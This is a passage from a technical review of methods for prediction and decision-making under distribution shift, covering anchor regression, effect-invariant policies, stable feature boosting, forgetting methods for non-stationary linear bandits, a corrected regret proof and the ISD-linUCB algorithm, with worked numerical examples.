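Better tests would need environments where some relationship in the data breaks. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. In the second case, a feature could lose its meaning overnight because staff started recording it differently.

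## Methods that keep some of the unstable information

An invariant policy either uses a feature or ignores it, and either choice can be wrong. It may be better to give some weight to a feature whose relationship to the reward changes only a little. A feature whose relationship reverses is still useful to a learner that knows the current direction. The learner may have no data from the new environment, only the patients' features, or their features and some outcomes, and this mostly determines how much of the unstable information it can safely use.

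### A penalty on errors that the environment predicts

With no data from the new environment, the learner has to decide in advance how far to rely on unstable features. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, reduce this decision to a single number. Their method needs an "anchor", a variable such as the hospital or the year that marks differences between environments and that none of the other variables influence. If the anchor is the hospital, each patient's prediction error Y − X·b is the sum of the hospital's average error and the patient's deviation from that average. Anchor regression picks the coefficients b that minimise

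average of (deviation)² + κ · average of (hospital's average error)²

with X and Y measured from their overall means. A larger κ (the papers write γ) makes it more costly for predictions to be systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

With κ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. With κ = 0, differences between the hospitals' averages do not affect the fit. As κ grows without limit, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, a standard way of estimating causal effects. In that limit, it gives the true causal effect only if the hospital affects the outcome solely through the recorded features.

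The method moves each hospital's average features and outcome √κ times as far from the overall mean, leaves deviations from the hospital averages unchanged, and runs least squares. With κ = 4, the hospitals' averages end up twice as far apart, so the model is trained on an exaggerated version of the observed differences between hospitals.

The theorem behind the method covers linear models in which each environment adds some amount to certain variables, and these shifts spread to whatever those variables influence. For any b, the penalised error equals the highest expected squared error over all shifts in the directions seen in training that are at most √κ times their typical size in training, so minimising it gives the lowest worst-case error over those shifts. The shifts may act on the features, the outcome or the hidden variables, provided that the training environments shifted the same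 variables.

### One feature, three penalties

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is 1 in one environment and −1 in another, equally common one:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The hidden variable H and both noise terms are standard normal. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, but X is also a proxy for H, so a steeper slope predicts better in training. For a slope b, the penalised error is (3 − b)² + (1 + κ)(1 − b)² + 1, which is lowest at

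b = (4 + κ)/(2 + κ)

Suppose a new environment replaces A with a shift t. The table shows the expected squared error for three penalties, calculated from these equations.

| Shift t | κ = 1 (b = 1.67) | κ = 5 (b = 1.29) | κ → ∞ (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The shifts in training have size 1. Least squares has the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to that size, and κ = 5 has the smallest for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal slope, b = 1, has the same error for every shift, but that error is lower than the error of κ = 5 only when the shift exceeds 3.46. Full invariance therefore gives up a fair amount of accuracy for little benefit if shifts that large are implausible.

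The causal slope isn't always the safe choice either. In another example from the same paper, where the shift acts on the hidden variable instead of the feature, the causal slope had a larger error than both least squares and anchor regression with κ = 5 at every size of shift.

Choosing κ requires some idea of how large future shifts will be. If all the variables are normally distributed, κ can also be chosen to minimise a given percentile of the expected squared error across environments like those in training. For the 95th percentile, κ is about 3.84. It makes sense to compare the solutions for κ = 0 and κ → ∞ first, because if they agree, every κ gives the same coefficients.

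A more serious limitation is that the penalty depends only on average errors. In the dosing example with two hospitals where c is 1 and −1, every variable has mean zero in both. The average error for a given action is therefore zero in each hospital for any coefficients, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression matches pooled least squares for every κ. With the hospital as its anchor, the method protects against changes in the variables' means, but not against a reversal in what X₁ indicates about U.

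### Anchor regression in intensive care

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on records of about 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the blood levels of lactate in 4 hours and creatinine in 24 hours. The anchor was the database a patient came from. Besides the linear method, the paper tested "anchor boosting", a new version that applies the penalty to boosted decision trees and isn't covered by the theorem.

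Each of six databases served in turn as the unseen target, with the other five as training data. Three more served only as targets because they were so different. One came from a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, one from a Chinese children's hospital, and one from patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital.

For creatinine, the penalty could lower anchor boosting's squared error by about 1% on four targets and about 3% on the children's hospital. To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues estimated how many local patients a purely local model would need to match each external model. The penalty roughly doubled that number for some targets, so a 1% gain can be equivalent to having data from many more local patients. They conclude that the method helps most on the most dissimilar targets. The percentages fit this conclusion, but the patient numbers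 give more mixed evidence, since by that measure the gain for the children's hospital was small.

These gains also assume the best κ for each target, which nobody knows in advance. When the researchers chose κ by holding out each training database in turn, they typically got a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the six main databases but too small for the other three. Prior knowledge of the shift size isn't enough to choose κ, because in the linear models the best κ also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. Making that penalty ten times stronger made the best κ about ten times smaller.

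The choice of anchor seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Staff assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient and violate the assumption that nothing influences the anchor. Using them as the anchor still improved predictions for some targets. These gains are uneven but encouraging, because earlier studies of intensive-care data found little benefit from many other methods of this kind.

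### Stability only where the decision needs it

Effect-invariance can keep more features because it requires only the differences in expected reward between actions to stay the same, not the rewards themselves.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best policy based on effect-invariant features does at least as well in a new environment as any fixed action. It also has the best worst case of all policies if some environment with the same feature distribution makes the other features useless, the same condition as in the theorem for invariant policies. They measure the worst case by the gain over a fixed reference action rather than by raw reward, so an environment where everyone does badly on every action doesn't count against a policy.

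Saengkyongam and colleagues applied the method to data from HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. In a 42-day trial with 37 adults, the app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to suggest a short walk. The reward was the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. The environments were the 27 users who had interacted with the app, with about 160 decisions per user.

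Four features were candidates for deciding when to send a suggestion. No subset of them passed the test of ordinary invariance, but five subsets passed the test of effect-invariance. These five were combinations of the time of day, the user's location and how much the user's step counts at that time had varied over the past week. Every subset that included the fourth feature, how often the user engaged with the app, failed clearly.

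The trial was already over, so new policies couldn't be tested on its participants. Instead, the evaluation held out one user at a time, learned a policy from the others' data, and simulated the held-out user's responses with a linear model fitted to that user's data. For 17 of the 27 users, the effect-invariant policy did better than a policy that used all four features. The average improvement was small but statistically significant (p = 0.008).

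The count alone is weak evidence, because if the two policies were equally good, one or the other would still win for at least 17 of the 27 users about a quarter of the time. The published test also uses the size of the differences, so the wins must generally have been larger than the losses. But it treats the 27 results as independent, even though any two of the learned policies share almost all their training data.

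To find effect-invariant features, the learner needs an environment label for each past decision and the earlier policy's action probabilities, or good estimates of them. If several subsets of features qualify, it also needs the features of patients in the new environment to pick the subset with the highest expected gain there. It doesn't need outcomes from the new environment.

### Relearning from patients without outcomes

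A new hospital may have many patients' features long before it has their outcomes. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how such data can sometimes reveal an unstable feature's current relationship to the outcome. Its method, stable feature boosting, is for classification. In the simplest case, the label Y is 0 or 1, and the features have a stable part X_S and an unstable part X_U.

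1. In the training environments, learn to predict the probability that Y = 1 from X_S.
2. In the new environment, treat these predictions as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, and train a second model to predict them from X_U.
3. Correct the second model for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Combine the two models by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of Y = 1 in the new environment as a whole.

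The third step uses the formula

Pr(Y = 1 | X_U) = (q + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where q is the second model's probability that the pseudo-label is 1, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct pseudo-labels among true 0s and true 1s. The learner can estimate both shares without any true labels if the stable predictor is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time.

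One of the paper's simulations shows how this works. Y is a fair coin toss, and X_S matches it 75% of the time in every environment. X_U matches it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A pseudo-label drawn with the stable predictor's probability is correct 62.5% of the time. Among test cases where X_U = 1, 40% of the pseudo-labels are 1, and the formula turns this into

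(0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.1

which is the true probability that Y = 1. The learner has discovered that X_U is now wrong nine times out of ten. By reading it in reverse, it can be right 90% of the time, although its only guidance came from a predictor that is right 75% of the time.

In the experiment, stable feature boosting reached 89.2% accuracy in the test environment. IRM, which is designed to use stable features, reached 74.9%, and a standard model that kept relying on X_U reached 9.9%. Stable feature boosting needs more data, however. In this example, estimating the meaning of X_U to a given precision takes roughly nine times as many cases without labels as with them (an original calculation that ignores the error in ε₀ and ε₁).

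### When pseudo-labels mislead

The correction assumes that X_S and X_U are independent once Y and the environment are known. Two symptoms of the same disease satisfy this if nothing else links them, but two measurements from the same blood sample probably don't, because a contaminated sample could distort both. X_U would then help to predict the errors in the pseudo-labels, and the learner would overestimate how much information X_U carries about Y. If X_U were an exact copy of X_S in the simulation above, the formula would give a "probability" of 1.5 when X_U = 1. The algorithm would cut this to 1, but the true value is 0.75.

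The method also fails if the features are informative only in combination. Let X_S and X_U be independent fair coin tosses, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Together they determine Y, but neither is informative alone, so the pseudo-labels carry no information about Y.

The independence assumption may be stricter than necessary. In a second simulation, X_S directly influenced X_U, yet adaptation raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. The paper suggests that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition, not yet identified, is enough.

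On PACS, a set of images in four styles, adaptation improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points, depending on which style was the new environment. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned. The gains on PACS are much smaller than those in the simulations, and it is unclear whether the assumption holds for real images.

In the dosing example, let the label Y be the better action, X₂ the stable feature and X₁ the unstable one. The joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ is the same whether c is 1 or −1, so no amount of unlabelled data (patients without rewards) can reveal the sign of c. Pseudo-labels based on X₂ would be unrelated to X₁, so the corrected model would give X₁ no weight. The learner would end up with the invariant policy, so the failure would at least be harmless. If the hospital also recorded X₃, the stable proxy for U, the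 learner could find c without rewards by measuring the covariance between X₁ and X₃, which equals c.

### When some local outcomes are available

A small sample with outcomes can settle what the features alone cannot. Saengkyongam and colleagues extend effect-invariance to this case by keeping the average treatment effect learned from past environments and using the new outcomes only to refine it. Suppose the effect of the treatment in the new environment is a function of the effect-invariant features X_S plus g·Z, where Z is an unstable feature. Past data give τ(X_S), the average effect among patients with the same X_S, and this average still holds in the new environment. The effect for an individual patient must then be

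τ(X_S) + g·(Z − average of Z given X_S)

Only g has to be estimated from the new outcomes, because the average of Z given X_S depends on features alone. If τ is 1 for one kind of patient and g is −2, a patient of that kind whose Z is one unit above the group's average has an effect of −1 and should not get the treatment. The general version replaces g·Z with any function of the unstable features, but it still requires the effect to be a sum of two separate parts. The HeartSteps experiment doesn't test this extension, because it uses no outcomes from the held-out user for training.

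Londschien and colleagues did test what local outcomes add in intensive care. Their linear method starts from the coefficients b_source that anchor regression learned from the external databases, and minimises

Σ (y − x·b)² + α·|b − b_source|²

over the local patients. For a single feature with mean zero and variance 1, the solution is the weighted average of the local and external estimates, with weights n and α for n local observations. So α acts like a number of imaginary local observations that agree with the external model. For boosted trees, they keep the splits of the external model and update only the predictions at the ends of the branches. The local patients also serve to choose α and κ by cross-validation, which removes the need to guess the shift size.

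They compared this adapted model with the unchanged external model and with a model trained only on local data, using samples of 25 or more patients. With very few local patients, the external model was best, because refitting on so little data mostly added noise. With more patients, the adapted model was best, and with still more, the local model was best.

The boundaries varied a lot between databases and tasks. For five of the six main databases, a purely local model needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external model. The external data stopped being useful at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. The upper end of this range is less certain because only two of these databases contain as many as 50,000 patients, and the researchers extended the curves beyond the available data. For the children's hospital, a local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external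 model when predicting lactate or creatinine.

Londschien and colleagues note that a large foundation model for intensive care, which they had helped build, was also as useful as data from several thousand local patients. That model relies on scale, not invariance, so much of the benefit may come from the amount of external data rather than from the penalty.

These patient numbers assume that the local relationship stays the same while the data accumulate. If it changes every few hundred patients, a clinic may never have enough current data to ignore the external records, and would have to keep adapting its model. The linear refit is a fairly crude way to do this because it pulls every coefficient equally strongly towards its external value, whether or not that coefficient has ever changed.

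## Sliding windows, discounting and restarts

A clinic that has to keep adapting its model could also ignore outside records and learn only from its own recent patients. Sliding windows, discounting and restarts all work this way. They treat all p coefficients alike and need no environment labels, historical data or invariant component.

Their guarantees depend on how far the coefficient vector travels. The variation budget B_T is an upper bound on the total distance:

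|θ₂ − θ₁| + |θ₃ − θ₂| + … + |θ_T − θ_{T−1}| ≤ B_T

A jump from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) uses 2 units of the budget. Moving gradually between the same points along a half circle uses about 3.14 units, however long it takes, and moving back uses the same amount again.

### Three ways to forget

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, use a sliding window. At round t, their algorithm fits the coefficients to the last w rounds only, by choosing the θ that minimises

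λ·|θ|² + Σ (r_s − x_s·θ)², summed over s = t − w, …, t − 1

where r_s is the reward in round s and x_s is the feature list of the chosen action.

Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, keep every round but multiply its squared error by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each round that has passed since. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective memory and equals 100 rounds for γ = 0.99. With this γ, an observation 100 rounds old counts 37% as much as a new one, and one 500 rounds old counts less than 1%.

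The simplest method is the restart. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, run LinUCB for H rounds, delete everything it has learned, and start again.

All three methods choose actions as LinUCB does, but they compute the uncertainty bonus only from the remembered data. If the learner hasn't tried a direction for a long time, its bonus grows back to its initial size, which prompts the learner to try that direction again.

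A sliding window must store the last w rounds in full so that it can subtract the oldest one, while discounting and restarts store only running totals. Russac and colleagues' version of discounting keeps two p-by-p matrices of these totals, but Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2023) show in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* that one matrix is enough.

A window and a discount with the same effective memory phase out old data at different rates. For a single coefficient on a feature that always equals 1, a discounted estimate with γ = 0.99 is exactly as noisy as a plain average over the last 199 rounds, and its data are on average just as old. In general, a discount with an effective memory of m = 1/(1 − γ) rounds resembles a window of 2m − 1 rounds (an original calculation). The two still differ after a sudden jump. After 100 rounds, 37% of the discounted weight falls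 on data from before the jump, compared with about 50% for the window. After 199 rounds, the window contains no old data, but the discounted estimate still gives them a weight of 14%.

### Noise from a short memory, bias from a long one

Every forgetting method requires choosing how much past data to use. Using more data averages out more of the noise, but the average then includes coefficient values that are further out of date.

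Suppose the single coefficient drifts by v per round, and the noise has variance σ². The estimate from a window of n rounds lags by about v·n/2, and noise adds σ²/n to its squared error. The total squared error is lowest when n³ = 2σ²/v². With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best window is about 126 rounds. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long.

For a bandit with p coefficients that restarts every H rounds, we can derive the regret in the same way if we leave out constants and logarithms. There are two costs:

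- *Learning.* If θ_t were constant, LinUCB would have a regret of order p√H in each stretch of H rounds. There are T/H stretches, so the total is pT/√H.
- *Drift.* Zhao and colleagues prove that drift shifts any predicted reward by at most about √(pH) times the distance that θ_t has travelled since the last restart. Over the H rounds of a stretch, this adds up to √p·H^(3/2) times the distance travelled in that stretch, and over all stretches to √p·H^(3/2)·B_T.

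A longer H lowers the learning cost and raises the drift cost. The best compromise is where the two are equal:

H = p^(1/4)·(T/B_T)^(1/2)

regret of order p^(7/8)·T^(3/4)·B_T^(1/4)

With p = 10, T = 10,000 and B_T = 1, the learner should restart about every 178 rounds, and the bound is about 7,500, compared with 1,000 for the stationary rate p√T. That is a large increase for a modest amount of change, since a full reversal from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) would use twice as much variation. Because the bound omits constants, we can't read 7,500 as a forecast. But it amounts to 0.75 per round when expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, which is a weak guarantee.

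The bound also improves slowly as the drift decreases. Per round, it is p^(7/8)·(B_T/T)^(1/4), so the drift has to become 16 times slower to halve it. The invariant policy, by contrast, does not benefit from slower drift.

### A mistaken proof and its correction

The first papers on all three methods claimed a better rate, p^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·B_T^(1/3). Their proofs relied on a lemma stating that drift can't move the estimated coefficients further from the current θ_t than θ_t has moved. The regret from drift would then be only H·B_T, and the best H would be (pT/B_T)^(2/3). In the example above, that is 2,154 rounds instead of 178.

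The lemma is true for a single coefficient, because the estimate is then a weighted average of past values, and an average can't be further from the current value than the most distant of those values. With two or more coefficients, it can fail badly. Suppose a learner tries an action with features (1, 0) many times. The first coefficient then falls from 1 to 0.9, and the learner switches to an action with features (1, 0.1). The second coefficient is zero throughout. The average reward is 1 before the change and 0.9 after it, and the only coefficients that fit both averages are (1, −1). This fit attributes to the second feature a change that happened over time, so the estimate is wrong by about 1 even though θ_t moved by only 0.1.

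Zhao and colleagues prove that no constant makes the lemma true. In their example, the learner also sees two batches of similar but not identical features, and the factor by which least squares can magnify the drift grows at least as fast as 0.056·√H. Its computed value is 5.9 for H = 3,000 and 18.5 for H = 30,000. They trace the mistake to a step that assumes the product of two symmetric matrices has the properties of a symmetric matrix, which in general it doesn't.

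Cheung and colleagues made the error first, and Russac and colleagues repeated it, as did Zhao and colleagues in the first version of their own paper. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also reports the gap and offers a fix. The revised version of Cheung and colleagues' paper keeps the better rate but adds the assumption that every action's feature list lies along one of p fixed perpendicular directions. This holds in an ordinary bandit, where each action has its own average reward, but it rules out most problems with patients, who differ in several features at once.

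The correction changes the proven guarantees but not the algorithms. A magnified error in the coefficients doesn't have to cause bad decisions, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether the slower rate comes from the method or the analysis. The correction does affect practice because it changes the recommended memory, which for the same problem is 178 rounds under one version of the theory and 2,154 under the other.

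### How much of the gap remains

No algorithm can in general achieve regret below order p^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·B_T^(1/3). Cheung and colleagues prove this by dividing time into blocks and giving each block new coefficients, all of the same small size, with the signs that are hardest for the learner. Because the coefficients are so small, the learner needs roughly the whole block to work out their signs, and then they change. Each block therefore adds about as much regret as a new stationary problem, and the variation budget B_T limits the number of blocks.

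The mistaken upper bound matched this lower bound exactly, so the problem briefly looked solved. The corrected upper bound grows as T^(3/4), while the lower bound grows as T^(2/3). Wang and colleagues improved the dependence on p, mostly by taking p into account when setting the discount, but did not improve the dependence on T.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, closed most of the gap for a learner that knows B_T. Their method also restarts at fixed intervals, but it replaces LinUCB with an algorithm that tolerates a slightly wrong model. Within a block, the true rewards differ from those of a fixed linear model by at most the distance that θ_t travels. Their analysis doesn't require the estimated coefficients to be close to the true ones, which is where the old proof failed. In the example with features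 (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the fixed coefficients (1, 0) mispredict the later rewards by only 0.1, even though the least-squares estimate is off by 1.

Their algorithm's regret over a block of H rounds is at most of order p√H + √p·H·ε, where ε is the largest error of the fixed model in that block. Summing over blocks gives

pT/√H + √p·H·B_T

The loss from drift is smaller than in Zhao and colleagues' analysis by a factor of √H, so the learner can use a longer memory. Because ε isn't known in advance, a master algorithm chooses at random among several learners, each set up for a different amount of error, and over time chooses those with higher rewards more often.

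The table compares the results for p = 10, T = 10,000 and B_T = 1, again without constants or logarithms.

| Result | Order of regret | Value in the example | Recommended memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, restarts | p^(7/8)·T^(3/4)·B_T^(1/4) | 7,500 | 178 rounds |
| Wang and colleagues, discounting | p^(3/4)·T^(3/4)·B_T^(1/4) | 5,600 | 316 rounds |
| Hu and colleagues, restarts | p√T + p^(5/6)·T^(2/3)·B_T^(1/3) | 4,200 | 1,000 rounds |
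| Cheung and colleagues, lower bound | p^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·B_T^(1/3) | 2,200 | – |

The powers of T and B_T in Hu and colleagues' bound now match the lower bound, but the power of p is still slightly too high. They show that if each round offers only K actions, restarting a more elaborate variant of LinUCB replaces p^(5/6) with √p times a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to problems with no limit on the number of actions.

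Both of their results require the path of θ_t to be fixed in advance, so they don't cover readers who tire of a topic because the algorithm keeps showing it. For methods that use LinUCB itself, including a discounting method from 2025, Hu and colleagues still list T^(3/4) as the best available rate.

### Abrupt and slow change in experiments

Russac and colleagues simulated two problems with two coefficients and 6,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the abrupt problem, θ_t jumped from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) after 1,000 rounds, to (0, 1) after 2,000 and to (0, −1) after 3,000. LinUCB without forgetting kept losing reward at a steady rate for long periods after the last jump. The sliding-window and discounted algorithms adapted to each jump after a delay. An oracle version of LinUCB, which was given the jump times and restarted at each one, did best.

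They also tested dLinUCB, which is designed to detect changes. It keeps a pool of LinUCB models and adds a new one when the predictions of all the existing models have been wrong too often over the last 200 rounds. It detected the first jump in 95% of runs, the second in none and the third in 6%. It came closer to the oracle when the rewards were less noisy.

In the slow problem, θ_t moved along a quarter circle for 3,000 rounds and then stopped. No single step was large enough for dLinUCB to detect, so it performed just like LinUCB. The sliding window and discounting tracked the movement well because they forget old data without having to detect a change.

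A third experiment used 50 features from a month of advertising data. The researchers simulated rewards from a regression on real clicks, then reversed the sign of 60% of the coefficients after 4,000 rounds. Plain LinUCB did better than the forgetting methods before the reversal because it used all the data, but the forgetting methods recovered much faster afterwards. Forgetting old data thus protects against sudden changes but lowers performance in stable periods.

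Zhao and colleagues ran a longer simulation, with 50,000 rounds and 20 actions but again only two coefficients. With abrupt changes, restarts did slightly better than the sliding window, and both beat discounting. With a slow drift along a half circle, discounting did best. Discounting took almost twice as long to run because of its second matrix.

These rankings may depend more on memory length than on how the methods forget old data. All three methods had the same nominal memory of τ rounds. By the calculation above, discounting then behaves like a window of about 2τ rounds, while a learner that restarts every τ rounds has on average only τ/2 rounds of data. Discounting therefore had the longest memory and restarts the shortest, which would favour discounting under slow drift and restarts after jumps. A fairer comparison would tune each method's memory separately.

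The theory didn't give a good value either. Zhao and colleagues set τ to ten times the value their formula gives, which suggests that the formula makes the memory too short in practice. That would fit with the longer memory Hu and colleagues recommend based on their analysis.

### Choosing the memory without knowing B_T

All the recommended memories depend on B_T, which a clinic can't know in advance. Cheung and colleagues' bandit-over-bandit method treats the choice of memory as another bandit problem. Zhao and colleagues apply it to restarts by dividing time into episodes of p√T rounds. In each episode, a second algorithm picks a restart period from a list whose entries roughly double, then uses the episode's total reward to evaluate that choice.

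This keeps the T^(3/4) rate without any knowledge of B_T, but the guarantee applies to very long horizons. With p = 10 and T = 10,000, an episode lasts 1,000 rounds, so there are only ten episodes. If |θ_t| is at most 1, the list has eight restart periods, and ten episodes are barely enough to try each once. An episode's reward also depends on how θ_t moved during it, so a good restart period can look bad by chance. For an algorithm with the better T^(2/3) rate, the search adds a term of order T^(3/4), which can cancel the improvement when B_T is small.

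### Restarting when a change is detected

If θ_t changes by a few large jumps, restarting on a fixed schedule is wasteful. An oracle that restarts at each jump faces N stationary problems of about T/N rounds each, so its regret is of order N·p√(T/N), or p√(NT). In the running example, if a single jump halfway through uses the whole budget, this is about 1,400, far below the bound of 7,500 for scheduled restarts. A learner that could detect the jumps quickly would do nearly as well as the oracle and wouldn't need to know B_T.

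MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021, was the leading method of this kind for several years. It runs an existing bandit or reinforcement-learning algorithm and restarts that algorithm when its rewards are no longer consistent with a stationary environment. Wang and colleagues describe MASTER's guarantee as optimal for both abrupt and gradual change, even though the method needs no prior knowledge of either.

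Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, dispute MASTER's guarantee. MASTER schedules copies of the underlying algorithm at random, and they argue that the proof conditions on an event that changes the schedule's probabilities, but then uses the original probabilities. They say that, as far as they know, the error can't be fixed. They also calculate that in their reinforcement-learning settings MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could trigger, so in practice it would never restart. That problem is serious even if the proof turns out to be sound. Hu and colleagues (2026) still describe the MASTER result as near-optimal for fixed sets of actions, but until others have checked the objection to the proof, it seems safer to treat the guarantee as unproven.

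DARLING, their own method, looks for changes directly. It is for reinforcement learning with abrupt changes, where an episode has several steps (a bandit round is roughly a one-step episode). At regular intervals, the learner runs a probing episode with random actions and uses the data only to test whether any average reward or transition probability has shifted. When a test triggers, DARLING deletes everything and restarts the underlying algorithm.

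Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the regret of DARLING grows with √(NT), where N is now the number of changes, and that no method can improve on this rate. The proof requires that the changes are far enough apart and that the learner can reach whatever has changed. When rewards and transitions are linear in the features, matching the lower bound also requires knowing how easily the learner can reach the relevant directions. Gerogiannis and colleagues also report that DARLING consistently beat existing methods, including on problems with gradual drift. This is a little surprising after dLinUCB's failure on the quarter circle, but DARLING makes its own random probes and doesn't rely on whatever actions the learner happens to choose.

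The probes are also the main obstacle to using the method in medicine. Giving every fiftieth patient a random dose would make changes easier to detect, but few hospitals would allow it. Forgetting methods explore too, but they choose actions that still look promising given the available evidence.

### What forgetting wastes

Forgetting methods assume a linear reward model with bounded features and coefficients, and the tuned versions also assume a known B_T. They don't assume that any part of θ_t is fixed, or that the future will vary along the same directions as the past, so they avoid the error of treating a changing direction as fixed. They also soon discard estimates that have become wrong.

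It also deletes information that is still true or will become true again. In Zhao and colleagues' abrupt simulation, θ_t returns to an earlier value, (1, 0), for the entire second half. Even the oracle has to relearn this value from scratch, because a restart deletes everything.

Seasonal change shows how much regret this can add. Suppose θ_t alternates between a summer and a winter value, with p = 10 and ten seasons of 1,000 rounds each. Relearning the coefficients every season gives a regret of order 10·p√1,000, or about 3,200. A learner that stored both values and immediately recognised the season would learn each only once, over 5,000 rounds, for a total regret of about 1,400. The variation budget doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures only the size of the changes. If the two values are 2 apart, the nine switches use 18 units, the same as nine jumps of that size to new values.

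The waste is similar when only some of the coefficients change. In the advertising experiment, 40% of the coefficients stayed the same after the reversal, but the sliding window and discounting lost the old information about those too. If 7 of 10 directions are fixed, about 70% of the noise in each new estimate comes from relearning directions that could already be estimated from the old data. If the learner knew the fixed part exactly and had to learn only the other 3 directions, the restart formula would give a bound of about 2,600 instead of 7,500.

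A longer memory wouldn't solve this, because these methods use the same memory for every direction. The fixed directions are best estimated from the entire history, and the changing ones from perhaps the most recent few hundred rounds. A learner that restarts every 178 rounds uses less than 2% of a 10,000-round history at any time, even to estimate coefficients that have never changed.

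## Keeping the fixed part and relearning the rest online

ISD-linUCB (ISD stands for invariant subspace decomposition) is a bandit algorithm that Lazzaretto and colleagues published in March 2026. It learns the fixed part, β, from the T0 historical rounds and relearns only the changing part, δ_t, online, so it doesn't use the same memory for every direction. This works well when many directions are fixed and the history is long, but wrongly labelling a direction as fixed can reduce the reward in every round.

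### One round of ISD-linUCB

Before going online, the learner uses the historical data to estimate the invariant and residual subspaces, and then β. In each online round, it takes three steps:

1. It estimates δ_t from the earlier rounds of the current period as in the prediction method, by regressing the rewards minus β's predictions on the p_res varying coordinates, but with a small penalty λ on large coefficients.
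2. It builds a confidence set for β from the historical data and another for δ_t from the current period.
3. It works out the highest reward that any pair of vectors from the two sets predicts for each action, and picks the action for which this is highest.

Because the learner can choose the two vectors separately in step 3, the score of an action with feature list x is

x·(β̂ + δ̂_t) + bonus for uncertainty about β + bonus for uncertainty about δ_t

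With a long history, the bonus for β is tiny, so the learner explores almost entirely along the varying directions.

This invented example has one fixed direction, with an estimated coefficient of 1, and one varying direction. The learner has treated three patients since the last change.

| Fixed coordinate | Varying coordinate | Reward | Reward minus β's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
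| 1 | −1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

With λ = 0.1, regressing the last column on the varying coordinate gives δ̂ = −3.6/6.1, or about −0.59. For the next patient, the low dose has coordinates (1, 0) and the high dose has (2, 2). β alone predicts rewards of 1 and 2, so the high dose looks better. Adding δ̂ lowers the prediction for the high dose to 0.82, so the low dose now looks better. But with data from only three patients, δ̂ is still uncertain. With a weight of 1 on uncertainty, the high dose gets a bonus of 2/√6.1, or about 0.81, which raises its score to 1.63, so the learner tries it. If later rewards confirm the estimate, the bonus shrinks and the learner switches to the low dose.

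The learner can also re-estimate the subspaces and β as online data arrive, and it adds the rounds from finished periods to the history.

At the start of a period, δ̂_t is zero but its bonus is at its largest, so ISD-linUCB does not begin by cautiously following β alone. Lazzaretto suggests in the thesis that β can guide safe decisions when the reward function changes too fast for the learner to keep up. ISD-linUCB would need an added rule to fall back on β in this way.

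### What the theorems guarantee

Lazzaretto and colleagues prove three theorems that bound the regret over an online period of T rounds in which θ_t is constant, each assuming a different amount of prior knowledge. λ0 measures how well the historical data cover the feature space. It is the smallest average squared feature value along any direction, so it is 1 for uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance 1.

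| What the learner knows in advance | Order of regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Subspaces and β | √T · p_res |
| Subspaces only | √T · [p_res + (√(p_inv/λ0) + 1/λ0) · √(T/T0)] |
| Neither | √T · [p_res + p_res · √(T/(λ0·T0)) · (√p_inv + √max(λ0, 1/λ0))] |

A learner that knows the subspaces and β faces an ordinary bandit problem with p_res coefficients instead of p. If it has to estimate β, the error is of order 1/√T0 and causes a loss of about that size in every round. The analysis doesn't assume that online data will reduce this error, so the loss adds up to order T/√T0. Errors in the subspaces increase the loss further, because the learner misses part of β and its estimate of β picks up some of the old values of δ_t.

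LinUCB has regret of order p√T, so we can compare the algorithms by the factor multiplying √T. The next table gives this factor for p = 10, p_res = 3, T = 500 and λ0 = 1, without constants or logarithms (original calculations).

| Historical rounds (T0) | Subspaces and β known | Subspaces known | Neither known | LinUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 10 |
| 3,500 | 3 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 10 |
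| 8,000 | 3 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 10 |

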